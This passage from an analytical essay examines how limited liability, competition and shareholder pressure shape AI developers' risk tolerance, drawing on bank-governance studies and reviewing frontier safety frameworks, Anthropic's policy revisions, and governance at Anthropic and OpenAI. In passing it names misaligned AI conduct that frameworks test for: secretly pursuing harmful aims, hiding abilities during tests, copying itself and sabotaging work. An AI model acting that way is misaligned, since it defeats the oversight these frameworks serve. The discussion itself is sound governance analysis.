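The ceiling also makes a firm indifferent to how bad the worst case is. If the possible harm doubles to $20,000 billion, society's cut-off falls to 0.5 percent, while the developer's stays at 3.8 percent. A poorer developer has even less reason for caution. With equity of $100 billion and the same possible gain, its cut-off would be 16.7 percent.

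Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, tested whether firms behave this way. A Supreme Court decision had strengthened the protection of some American parent companies against their subsidiaries' environmental cleanup costs. Akey and Appel compared the affected subsidiaries with others before and after the decision, and found that the stronger protection raised toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent. The increase seems to have come from lower investment in pollution control rather than higher production. The effect is fairly modest, but the plants did not choose the change in the law, so the study is better evidence of cause than a simple comparison of protected and unprotected firms.

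Compulsory insurance would in principle correct the decision to go ahead. An insurer would charge the hypothetical developer $200 billion to cover a 2 percent chance of $10 trillion of harm. That premium is ten times what the developer could gain, so it would drop the release. But Shavell warned that if insurers cannot observe how careful a firm is, full insurance gives the firm less reason to take care than it had without insurance, because it no longer risks even its own assets.

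A law could instead require firms to have a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects that this shuts out firms that could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case, such as a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 and possible losses of several million. Shavell (2005) raised the same concern about compulsory insurance in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

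Safety rules avoid the problem of unpaid damages because they apply before anyone is hurt. But a firm that follows them does not pay for the remaining risk, so it may still build a plant or a model that would be better left unbuilt.

### How competition raises the cut-off

The example so far assumes that the developer loses nothing by waiting. A developer with rivals may lose customers, staff and investors to whichever company releases first. If holding back would cost the invented developer $10 billion, release pays at any probability below (20 + 10) / (20 + 500), or 5.8 percent, although the model is no safer than before. Lehman Brothers similarly stopped enforcing its limit on single transactions because the limit had cost it business.

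Competition also makes restraint look pointless. A company protects few people by holding back a model if a rival will soon release an equally dangerous one. The rival's directors can reason the same way, and then both models come out. Suppose five developers each release a model with an independent 2 percent chance of disaster. Each developer is within its own cut-off of 3.8 percent, but together they create a 9.6 percent chance of at least one disaster.

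A company can add to the pressure without releasing anything dangerous itself. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a company that publishes an advanced system and details about it, which helps others catch up. The leading developers may then rush out new products carelessly. If one of those products hurts someone, the victim could hardly sue the company whose publication started the rush.

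### Why shareholder value is a poor guide

Corporate boards usually try to maximise the value of the company's shares. Armour and Gordon (2014), in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, explain why this normally makes sense. Managers' jobs and reputations depend on one firm, so they avoid risks that would suit shareholders with small stakes in many firms. Share options and legal protection for honest mistakes encourage managers to take these risks. Contracts, lawsuits and regulation are supposed to make the firm pay for any harm it does to others. If they work, the harm lowers profits and the share price, which gives managers a reason to prevent it.

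Armour and Gordon argue that these controls largely fail for a bank whose collapse would damage the whole economy. A business that cannot get a loan after the collapse may never have had a contract with the bank, and courts do not usually award damages for purely financial losses. For example, after an oil spill, a beachfront hotel with oil in its swimming pool can claim lost profits, but a hotel a few streets inland ordinarily cannot, even if its guests have all cancelled. A collapsed bank could not pay much in any case, and governments often rescue large banks to prevent a collapse.

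Society has to rely mainly on regulation to limit harm to outsiders, but managers who want a higher share price have a reason to weaken it. They can try to reduce the harm their business does, or they can look for gaps in the rules and lobby for looser ones. Armour and Gordon think lobbying will often be cheaper.

Their example shows that most shareholders may lose as well. A bank has $1 million of equity, half owned by a manager and half by diversified shareholders, who also own $100 million of shares in other companies. The manager can choose a strategy with a 90 percent chance of gaining $333,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing all the bank's equity. The bank's average gain is about $200,000, half of which goes to the manager.

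But if the bank fails, the whole stock market falls by 10 percent, and the diversified shareholders lose $10 million on their other shares. Because the chance of failure is 10 percent, their expected loss is $1 million. They gain $100,000 from the bank, so on average they are $900,000 worse off. The bank's share price can still rise, because investors who sold its shares would still bear the whole $1 million expected loss from a market fall and would miss the gain.

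The same conflict could arise in AI. A pension fund that owns shares in a developer probably also owns shares in hundreds of other companies that a catastrophe would damage. A manager who maximises the developer's share price may therefore not be doing what the fund wants.

### What happened at banks

If owners gain from risks that others partly bear, banks with more powerful owners should take more risk. Laeven and Levine (2009) examined this in an international sample of banks. According to the summary in *Corporate Governance and Bank Insolvency Risk* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues, 2014), banks took more risk when their large owners had a claim on a bigger share of the profits. Deposit insurance, under which a public scheme repays depositors if the bank cannot, was associated with more risk only at banks with a large owner.

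Anginer and colleagues ran a related test on banks in 22 countries from 2004 to 2008. They scored each bank on 44 features that give ordinary shareholders more power, such as the make-up of the board and the absence of barriers to takeovers. Banks with higher scores were closer to insolvency. The link was stronger for large banks and in countries with sound public finances, where a government could most easily afford a rescue. This pattern fits the idea that powerful shareholders like risk more when someone else will cover the losses, and it is hard to explain if they like risk equally everywhere.

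Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The credit crisis around the globe*, compared the share returns of large banks during the financial crisis, from July 2007 to December 2008. The sample covered 164 banks in 32 countries, each with assets above $50 billion, according to Todesco, in *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis*. Their shares lost 52 percent on average. The worst-performing quarter of banks had gained more in 2006 than the best-performing quarter. Their shares rose 39 percent that year and then lost 85 percent in the crisis, while those of the best performers rose 26 percent and then lost 15 percent.

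Beltratti and Stulz used board independence, committees, size and transparency to measure how shareholder-friendly each bank's board was. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did significantly worse in the crisis. They had been no less risky beforehand, and Stulz (2012) reports in *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?* that they were already closer to default in 2006.

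This does not prove that the boards knowingly took risks at other people's expense. In an earlier version, *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?* (2009), Beltratti and Stulz warned against concluding that good governance is bad. They thought the boards had pushed for risks that seemed profitable but turned out unexpectedly badly. Share returns also measure losses to owners, not to the public.

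However, Anginer and colleagues cite research showing that American commercial banks were much less likely to fail between 2007 and 2010 if their outside directors and chief officers owned large stakes. De Haan and Vlahu surveyed the evidence on governance and bank performance and found it less than conclusive. Even so, the studies make it unsafe to assume that a board which serves its shareholders well will also choose a level of risk that suits the public.

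After the financial crisis, many reforms tried to align managers' interests more closely with investors'. Schwarcz (2015), in *Misalignment*, objects that this does nothing to close the gap between the interests of investors and those of the public. That gap may be one reason the risk committees required by the Dodd-Frank Act had no measurable effect on risk. Wishnick (2026), in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime*, finds that the Federal Reserve never gave those committees an explicit duty to protect the bank's soundness and did not tie their members' pay to it.

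### What carries over to AI developers

The general incentive also applies to frontier AI firms, and the bank studies suggest that owners who gain from risks that others partly bear do not reliably restrain their managers.

But extra capital protects a bank's depositors as well as making its owners more careful, whereas in an AI developer it mainly changes how the owners behave. If the invented developer's equity doubled to $1,000 billion, its cut-off would fall from 3.8 to about 2 percent, but a disaster would kill just as many people.

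The causes of the harm also differ. A bank's collapse itself damages other firms, which is why governments step in to prevent it. An AI developer can be highly profitable when someone misuses its model, and rescuing the company would do little for the victims. We can therefore infer little about AI companies from the finding that banks take more risk where rescues are likely.

Armour and Gordon expect shareholder value to cause less trouble outside finance. When a company directly injures people or damages property, the victims can sue. Governments may threaten its licences instead of rescuing it, as the American government did after BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill. By 2013 BP had recorded $42.7 billion in costs from the spill. Armour and Gordon mention faulty software as a possible exception, since it may cause purely financial losses. A business that loses sales because an AI system has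 disabled a payment network might be in the same position as the inland hotel.

### Whether developers have other reasons for care

Unlike a factory owner who lives far from the pollution, developers' directors and staff would also suffer in a catastrophe. How much this restrains them depends on the kind of catastrophe. If an epidemic killed a million people at random out of eight billion, each director would have a one in 8,000 chance of dying. A disaster that threatened everyone would give directors a much stronger personal reason to avoid it, but it would also do far more harm to others, so the level of risk they ought to accept would fall as well. If a rival is about to create the same danger, holding back does little for the directors' own safety.

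People can also take ruinous risks because they think the risks are small. Stulz's list of the bank chief executives with the largest holdings in their own firms includes James Cayne of Bear Stearns ($1,062 million) and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers ($911.5 million). Both firms collapsed in 2008. Stulz's evidence suggests that chief executives took the exposures that later did badly because they thought they would benefit shareholders and themselves.

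Concern for its reputation restrains a firm mainly when the people it harms can take their business elsewhere. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, examined American companies that had broken environmental rules. The companies' market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties cost them, which suggests that damage to their reputations cost them little more. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the finding and got a similar result with newer data. An AI catastrophe would surely provoke more anger than an ordinary pollution case, and a developer might lose its customers and staff. But the developer would still lose at most its equity, and the 3.8 percent cut-off already includes that entire loss.

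Liability works better for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Even then, Weil argues, American courts in negligence cases usually ask only whether the developer took well-established precautions, not whether it should have released the model at all. Weil would apply strict liability to the most advanced systems, making developers liable for the harm these cause however careful they had been, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Shavell found that negligence law can give a firm with few assets a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does, because enough care frees the firm from liability altogether. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability gives the stronger reason when precautions cost money, as most of a developer's would.

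For harms too large for any company or insurer to pay for, Weil proposes extra damages after a near miss. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. A court would charge the company for those injuries and for the risk that a similar system might have caused a catastrophe. Weil concedes that how well this works depends on how often near misses occur. If there were 1,000 for every catastrophe, courts could in effect charge for a disaster 1,000 times larger than the biggest insurable loss, but if there were only ten, the charge would be far too small for the worst cases. Courts would also have to estimate how much harm the catastrophe would have caused.

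The remaining objection is that developers may be too cautious, because most of the benefits of AI go to other people. This could well be right for moderate harms. Suppose the worst outcome of the invented release were $400 billion of damage, which the developer could pay in full. The developer's cut-off would be 4.8 percent and society's would be 20 percent, so the developer would turn down many risks worth taking. The two cut-offs meet when the possible harm reaches $2,500 billion, and above that the developer takes too much risk.

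With a possible harm of $10,000 billion, the developer would be too cautious only if the total benefit exceeded $400 billion, more than 20 times the developer's own gain. Some medical advances might be worth that much. But the comparison should count only the benefits that society would lose if the developer waited. If a year's delay gave the developer time to make the model safer, patients would get most of the same treatments a year later. Some would die in the meantime, which is a serious loss, but society would still get most of the $100 billion. The developer, however, might lose its whole $20 billion to a rival by waiting.

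## The risk levels AI developers set for themselves

The hypothetical developer in the previous section would release a model if the chance of disaster were below 3.8 percent. Real developers rarely publish such a figure. They publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a stated level of ability. Twelve companies published one after promising to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Six others made the same promise but had not kept it when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published frameworks.

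### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for more safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets four in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the second if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred experts who can design a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, and the fourth covers models that greatly speed up research, especially AI research.

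A risk threshold combines a probability with a severity. For example, a developer might promise that its models will add at most one chance in 100,000 a year of an event that kills more than 1,000 people. A capability threshold describes only what the model can do. To work out the resulting risk to the public, the developer has to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model, how many will get past the safeguards, and how many of those will succeed.

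Developers prefer capability thresholds mainly because they can test a model before release, for example on biology problems, but have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the probability of one. Even capability thresholds are hard to define precisely. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one, or which safeguards will then be enough.

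Stating a number would also be awkward for the developer. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit risk tolerance lets outsiders see when a company weakens its standards.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) puts the decision about how much risk is acceptable first, in the planning stage, as the Basel Committee does for banks. A later stage compares the measured risk with that level. The paper sorts the field's unsolved problems into three kinds: those where scientists disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but companies don't do it. The lack of a risk threshold probably belongs partly to all three.

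Ziosi and colleagues also compare two international standards that define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A developer could follow ISO 31000 while managing only the risks to itself, so Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51.

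### The risk appetite behind a choice of safeguards

A developer that states no risk threshold still accepts some level of risk. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and its safeguards stop 99 percent of them. If each of the remaining ten has a one-in-10,000 chance of carrying out a mass-casualty attack, the yearly chance of an attack is about one in 1,000.

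Now suppose a stricter filter would stop 99.9 percent but would also turn away many biologists with legitimate questions. The yearly chance of an attack would fall to one in 10,000. A developer that keeps the looser filter accepts ten times as much risk to keep its customers happier, even if nobody at the company has calculated either probability and the board has never discussed them.

Anthropic's standard for the first weapons threshold has the same gap. The company recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. An engineer who thinks a 5 percent increase is significant will build a different filter from one who would accept a doubling.

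Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes beyond a capability threshold by describing how likely harm is. It argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model secretly pursuing harmful aims across many situations) is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. These phrases can cover a wide range of probabilities. If the chance of misalignment is 1 percent and safeguards would work 80 percent of the time, the remaining risk is 0.2 percent. If the chance is 5 percent and safeguards would work 60 percent of the time, the remaining risk is 2 percent, ten times as high. That difference could determine whether a public body tolerates the risk.

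### Twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers are at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. They scored each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, and gave more weight to those they thought more important. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

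| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
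| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |

The median score was 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new science.

Risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk tolerance, was the weakest group. Combining the companies' best practices would have earned only 39 percent in it. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, and they tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company could earn credit for a qualitative tolerance, such as a described scenario, so a demand for probabilities does not fully explain the low scores.

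These scores cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so good practices would not raise a company's score and broken promises would not lower it. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, whether or not it is set at a sensible level. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other raters have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, for instance, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, because it looked at more than the frameworks.

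The leading developers differ partly in what they count as a danger. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, divides the risk of losing control of a model into several kinds, including a model hiding its abilities during tests and a model copying itself. Only Google DeepMind covered all four areas that Stelling and colleagues looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. But it lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which leave the company free to do nothing.

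xAI, the developer of Grok, had specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and the final framework, published the next month, left them out. That does not prove xAI removed them because of Grok 4. But Lehman Brothers also changed its limit after exceeding it, and an outsider would want to see reasons that xAI had written down before the tests.

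Companies often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Most say they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, but do not say who can order or veto one. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* does describe a procedure, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

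### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic earned its high governance score with an earlier version of its policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

Every three to six months the company publishes a risk report, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide whether development and release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Unlike at a bank, the executives normally judge how much risk is justified and tell the board afterwards.

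The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic publishes each new version with a record of the changes. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

Anthropic gives some people inside the company a chance to object. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report. Staff can report violations anonymously, and at least one executive who receives these reports does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic.

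### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set out ascending AI Safety Levels, each with required safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards were not ready. This promise was close to a binding limit, although it did not give a probability of disaster.

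The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, kept the promise but loosened the testing rules. It extended the maximum interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six and dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between the models tested and the level of concern. In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that one round of tests was three days late and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin. The company argued that the short interval led to rushed work and that nobody yet knew how to calculate such a margin reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic had just failed to meet both of the rules it was changing.

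Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it withdrew a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May, it narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protecting models against sophisticated insiders.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures, which are meant to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, are mostly in the second group, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

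Anthropic argued that the public cares about total risk, not one company's share. It said that if a careful developer pauses while others go ahead, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses the means to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic replaced its old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. But if one rival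 is close behind and careless, neither commitment requires Anthropic to wait.

Anthropic published the new text and gave its reasons, so the rewrite was more open than Lehman Brothers' backdated increase. In principle, the same reasoning can also make the policy stricter, since the company would have to wait if it had a large lead.

The timing is less reassuring, because the old promise was about to matter more. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". This differs from raising a limit during a breach, and the competitive argument might have persuaded the company at any time. But the people who would have had to pause proposed the new rule, and nobody outside the company could reject it.

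### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

The argument for the rewrite depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, such as the models that rivals already offer. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrated the argument with numbers. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if someone else does. By that estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

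On those figures, the company makes disaster 20 percentage points less likely, but it also helps build something with a 20 percent chance of disaster. The calculation compares two companies and does not account for whether the people exposed would accept either risk.

The baseline can also move. Suppose every developer follows a rule that a new model may raise the risk from existing models by no more than a tenth. If that risk starts at 1 percent a year, the first release may raise it to 1.1 percent, and the next developer measures from there. The total can reach 2.6 percent after ten releases and 6.7 percent after twenty without anyone breaking the rule. If developers had to measure from the original 1 percent, the total could never pass 1.1 percent.

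Anthropic uses both kinds of baseline. When it judges whether a model could replace a weapons expert, it compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because that baseline is fixed, the company cannot declare a model harmless just because rivals' models have recently become as capable. When it decides whether to proceed, however, it may consider the risks that other developers' models pose at the time.

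The company has added some protection against abuse of the marginal-risk argument. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, the board and the trust must approve the risk report. The company must also compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These steps make the argument harder to use casually, but they do not limit total risk.

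Anthropic is not the only company that measures risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues found that several do, and warned that standards could fall across the industry as a result. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. If two companies had this rule, each would have to stay more protective than the other, which would at least slow the decline, but a third company without the rule could still lead both to lower their safeguards.

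### Anthropic reaches its AI research threshold

Anthropic's fourth threshold covers AI that can do the work of the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerates AI progress. The company counts acceleration as dramatic when it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and automated research is a plausible cause.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple their computing power each year and also become three times as efficient at using it, for a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, the improvement in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

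Anthropic has revised this threshold repeatedly. In April 2026 it clarified that AI progress itself has to double, not merely the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that keeping progress from slowing would not count. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate, because ninefold is what two years of threefold progress would produce, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic now requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, as well as twice the rate it would otherwise expect.

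Anthropic argued, fairly, that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend may continue without accelerating. But the change also made the threshold harder to reach while the company was getting closer to it, as JPMorgan's new risk model did for its traders. JPMorgan's change ended the breach, whereas Anthropic announced four months later that it had met the stricter test.

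It did so on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to its application to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on its overall pace of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is heading.

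Declaring a threshold met based on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof, like a bank cutting a position because its risk staff expect markets to become more volatile. But the bank's trader would have to sell something, whereas Anthropic's policy does not require a halt at this point. The company instead plans more ambitious security research, detailed monitoring of its own AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports reviewed by at least one independent outsider.

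### A six-week delay

Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

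Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculated a much smaller effect on safety. In a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

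The two assessments measure different things. A developer can lose much of its lead with little effect on when dangerous AI arrives, as the argument from marginal risk implies.

According to the same model, a less dramatic measure would have a larger effect. Anthropic has said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model and slows the use of models to build their successors. Lifland stresses that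 all these estimates are very uncertain.

The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes hold off training when its written policy does not require it to. The company had clarified in April that it was free to pause whenever it thought fit. But it has not made the new standard of security and alignment into a limit that others can check. When training resumes in January, the public will find it hard to tell whether the company met the standard or just decided to stop waiting. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the gap was just a normal break between training runs, and nobody in the discussion could rule that out.

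Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that continuing to develop AI is justified because good choices can make the risks "very small", and promises that the company would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Lifland doubts that very small risks are achievable without many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. Neither gives a number for "very small", so they may also disagree about what would count as success.

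### Who holds the votes

A developer's promise to stop depends on the people who can enforce it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, describes an unusual division of power between a trust and the founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else that shareholders decide, a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share.

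Ordinary shareholders therefore have almost no influence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". If most of the founders cannot agree, the founders' share of the vote follows the public shareholders' split. The founders lose that share once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days.

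This could help with one problem from the bank studies, where boards that served their shareholders well often took more risk. Investors who want faster growth cannot replace Anthropic's directors. The trust now has four members, including Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

The founders' incentives are less clear. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of them. Together they would then own about 2 percent and keep their majority of the votes. Giving away shares does not in itself lower the risk at which a release is profitable for them, because it shrinks their gains and losses by the same proportion. But it makes money a smaller part of the decision, which leaves more room for other motives, including concern for the public,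 ambition and the wish to be first.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people include the outsiders whose interests the Financial Stability Board's list for banks largely leaves to regulators, but they have no vote.

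The trust is also weaker than its power over the board suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz considers it a good governance body but not one that specialises in AI safety. The trust would matter most if it disagreed with the founders about a dangerous model, but the founders could then try to win over the employees, many of whom own shares.

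### The dismissals at OpenAI

Formal powers are of little use if the people who hold them never hear bad news. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

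The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. A developer has to protect its secrets, since a leak can create danger, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But an evaluator can only find what the company's staff are willing to discuss, and staff who see three researchers dismissed may say less next time, whatever the reason.

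The three at OpenAI were researchers, not heads of risk, so even a bank would not have had to explain their departure under the Basel Committee's rule on removing a chief risk officer. Still, a bank supervisor who suspected a bank of silencing its risk staff could interview them and read the investigation. In OpenAI's case, the public has only the conflicting accounts of the company and the researchers.

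## Whether a developer may decide for the people exposed

Even if a developer measured its risks honestly, chose a cautious limit and kept to it for years, the people exposed to the remaining risk would have had no part in choosing that limit. Legitimacy is the right to make a decision for other people, which differs from the skill to make it well. A surgeon knows far more than the patient but must still ask before operating. Developers likewise know more than the public about their models, but that does not give them the right to decide for the people exposed.

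The argument against letting them decide has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier developers expose other people to a risk of grave harm.
2. Anyone who imposes such a risk needs a justification that the people exposed could accept: their consent, a fair share in the benefits, or authorisation by a body that answers to them.
3. A tolerance that the developer sets alone supplies none of these.
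4. So the developer may not set the tolerance alone.

A developer may always take less risk than the public would tolerate, as a bank may hold more capital than its supervisor requires. A developer may also propose an acceptable level of risk and supply evidence for it, but it may not impose its own risk appetite on everyone else.

### Whether the risk is large enough to matter

AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous frontier models are. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes critics who claim that restricting models does little to prevent harm and hinders useful products. If they are right, restrictions may be a poor remedy, but the models could still endanger people.

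Developers themselves can hardly deny the risk. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) observed that prominent AI companies had largely defined the industry's risk thresholds and that models had started to approach those thresholds. Anthropic later announced that it would not broadly release Claude Mythos Preview. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) welcomed this as a sign that some of the people building AI had begun to act as if it might be dangerous.

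Expert disagreement is also a poor reason for calm. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that experts have been wrong before, so for everyone else the chance that they are wrong again may be the largest part of the risk. Someone who has checked a revolver and found it empty will normally say it is unloaded, but can still reasonably refuse to let another person point it at their head and pull the trigger.

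A more serious objection is that the risk to any one person may be tiny. In the invented example, the model's safeguards left a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of a mass-casualty attack. If the attack killed a million people at random out of eight billion, each person's chance of dying in it would be one in eight million a year, or about one in 100,000 over an 80-year life. Hansson reports that people who propose a threshold below which a risk of death can be ignored usually set it at one in 100,000 or one in a million. The risk in this example would just meet the looser threshold.

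But several developers may impose the same risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of strong individual rights and a minimal state, Nozick noted that many acts can together pose a significant danger even if the risk from each is too small to worry anyone. With ten such developers, the lifetime risk would be about one in 10,000, and Hansson found hardly any proposals to ignore a risk larger than that. If the disaster could kill everyone, even one developer would expose each person to a one-in-1,000 chance of death every year. The first premise therefore holds fairly easily for the worst disasters. For smaller ones, whether it holds depends on how many developers impose the risk and for how long.

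### Risks that need nobody's permission

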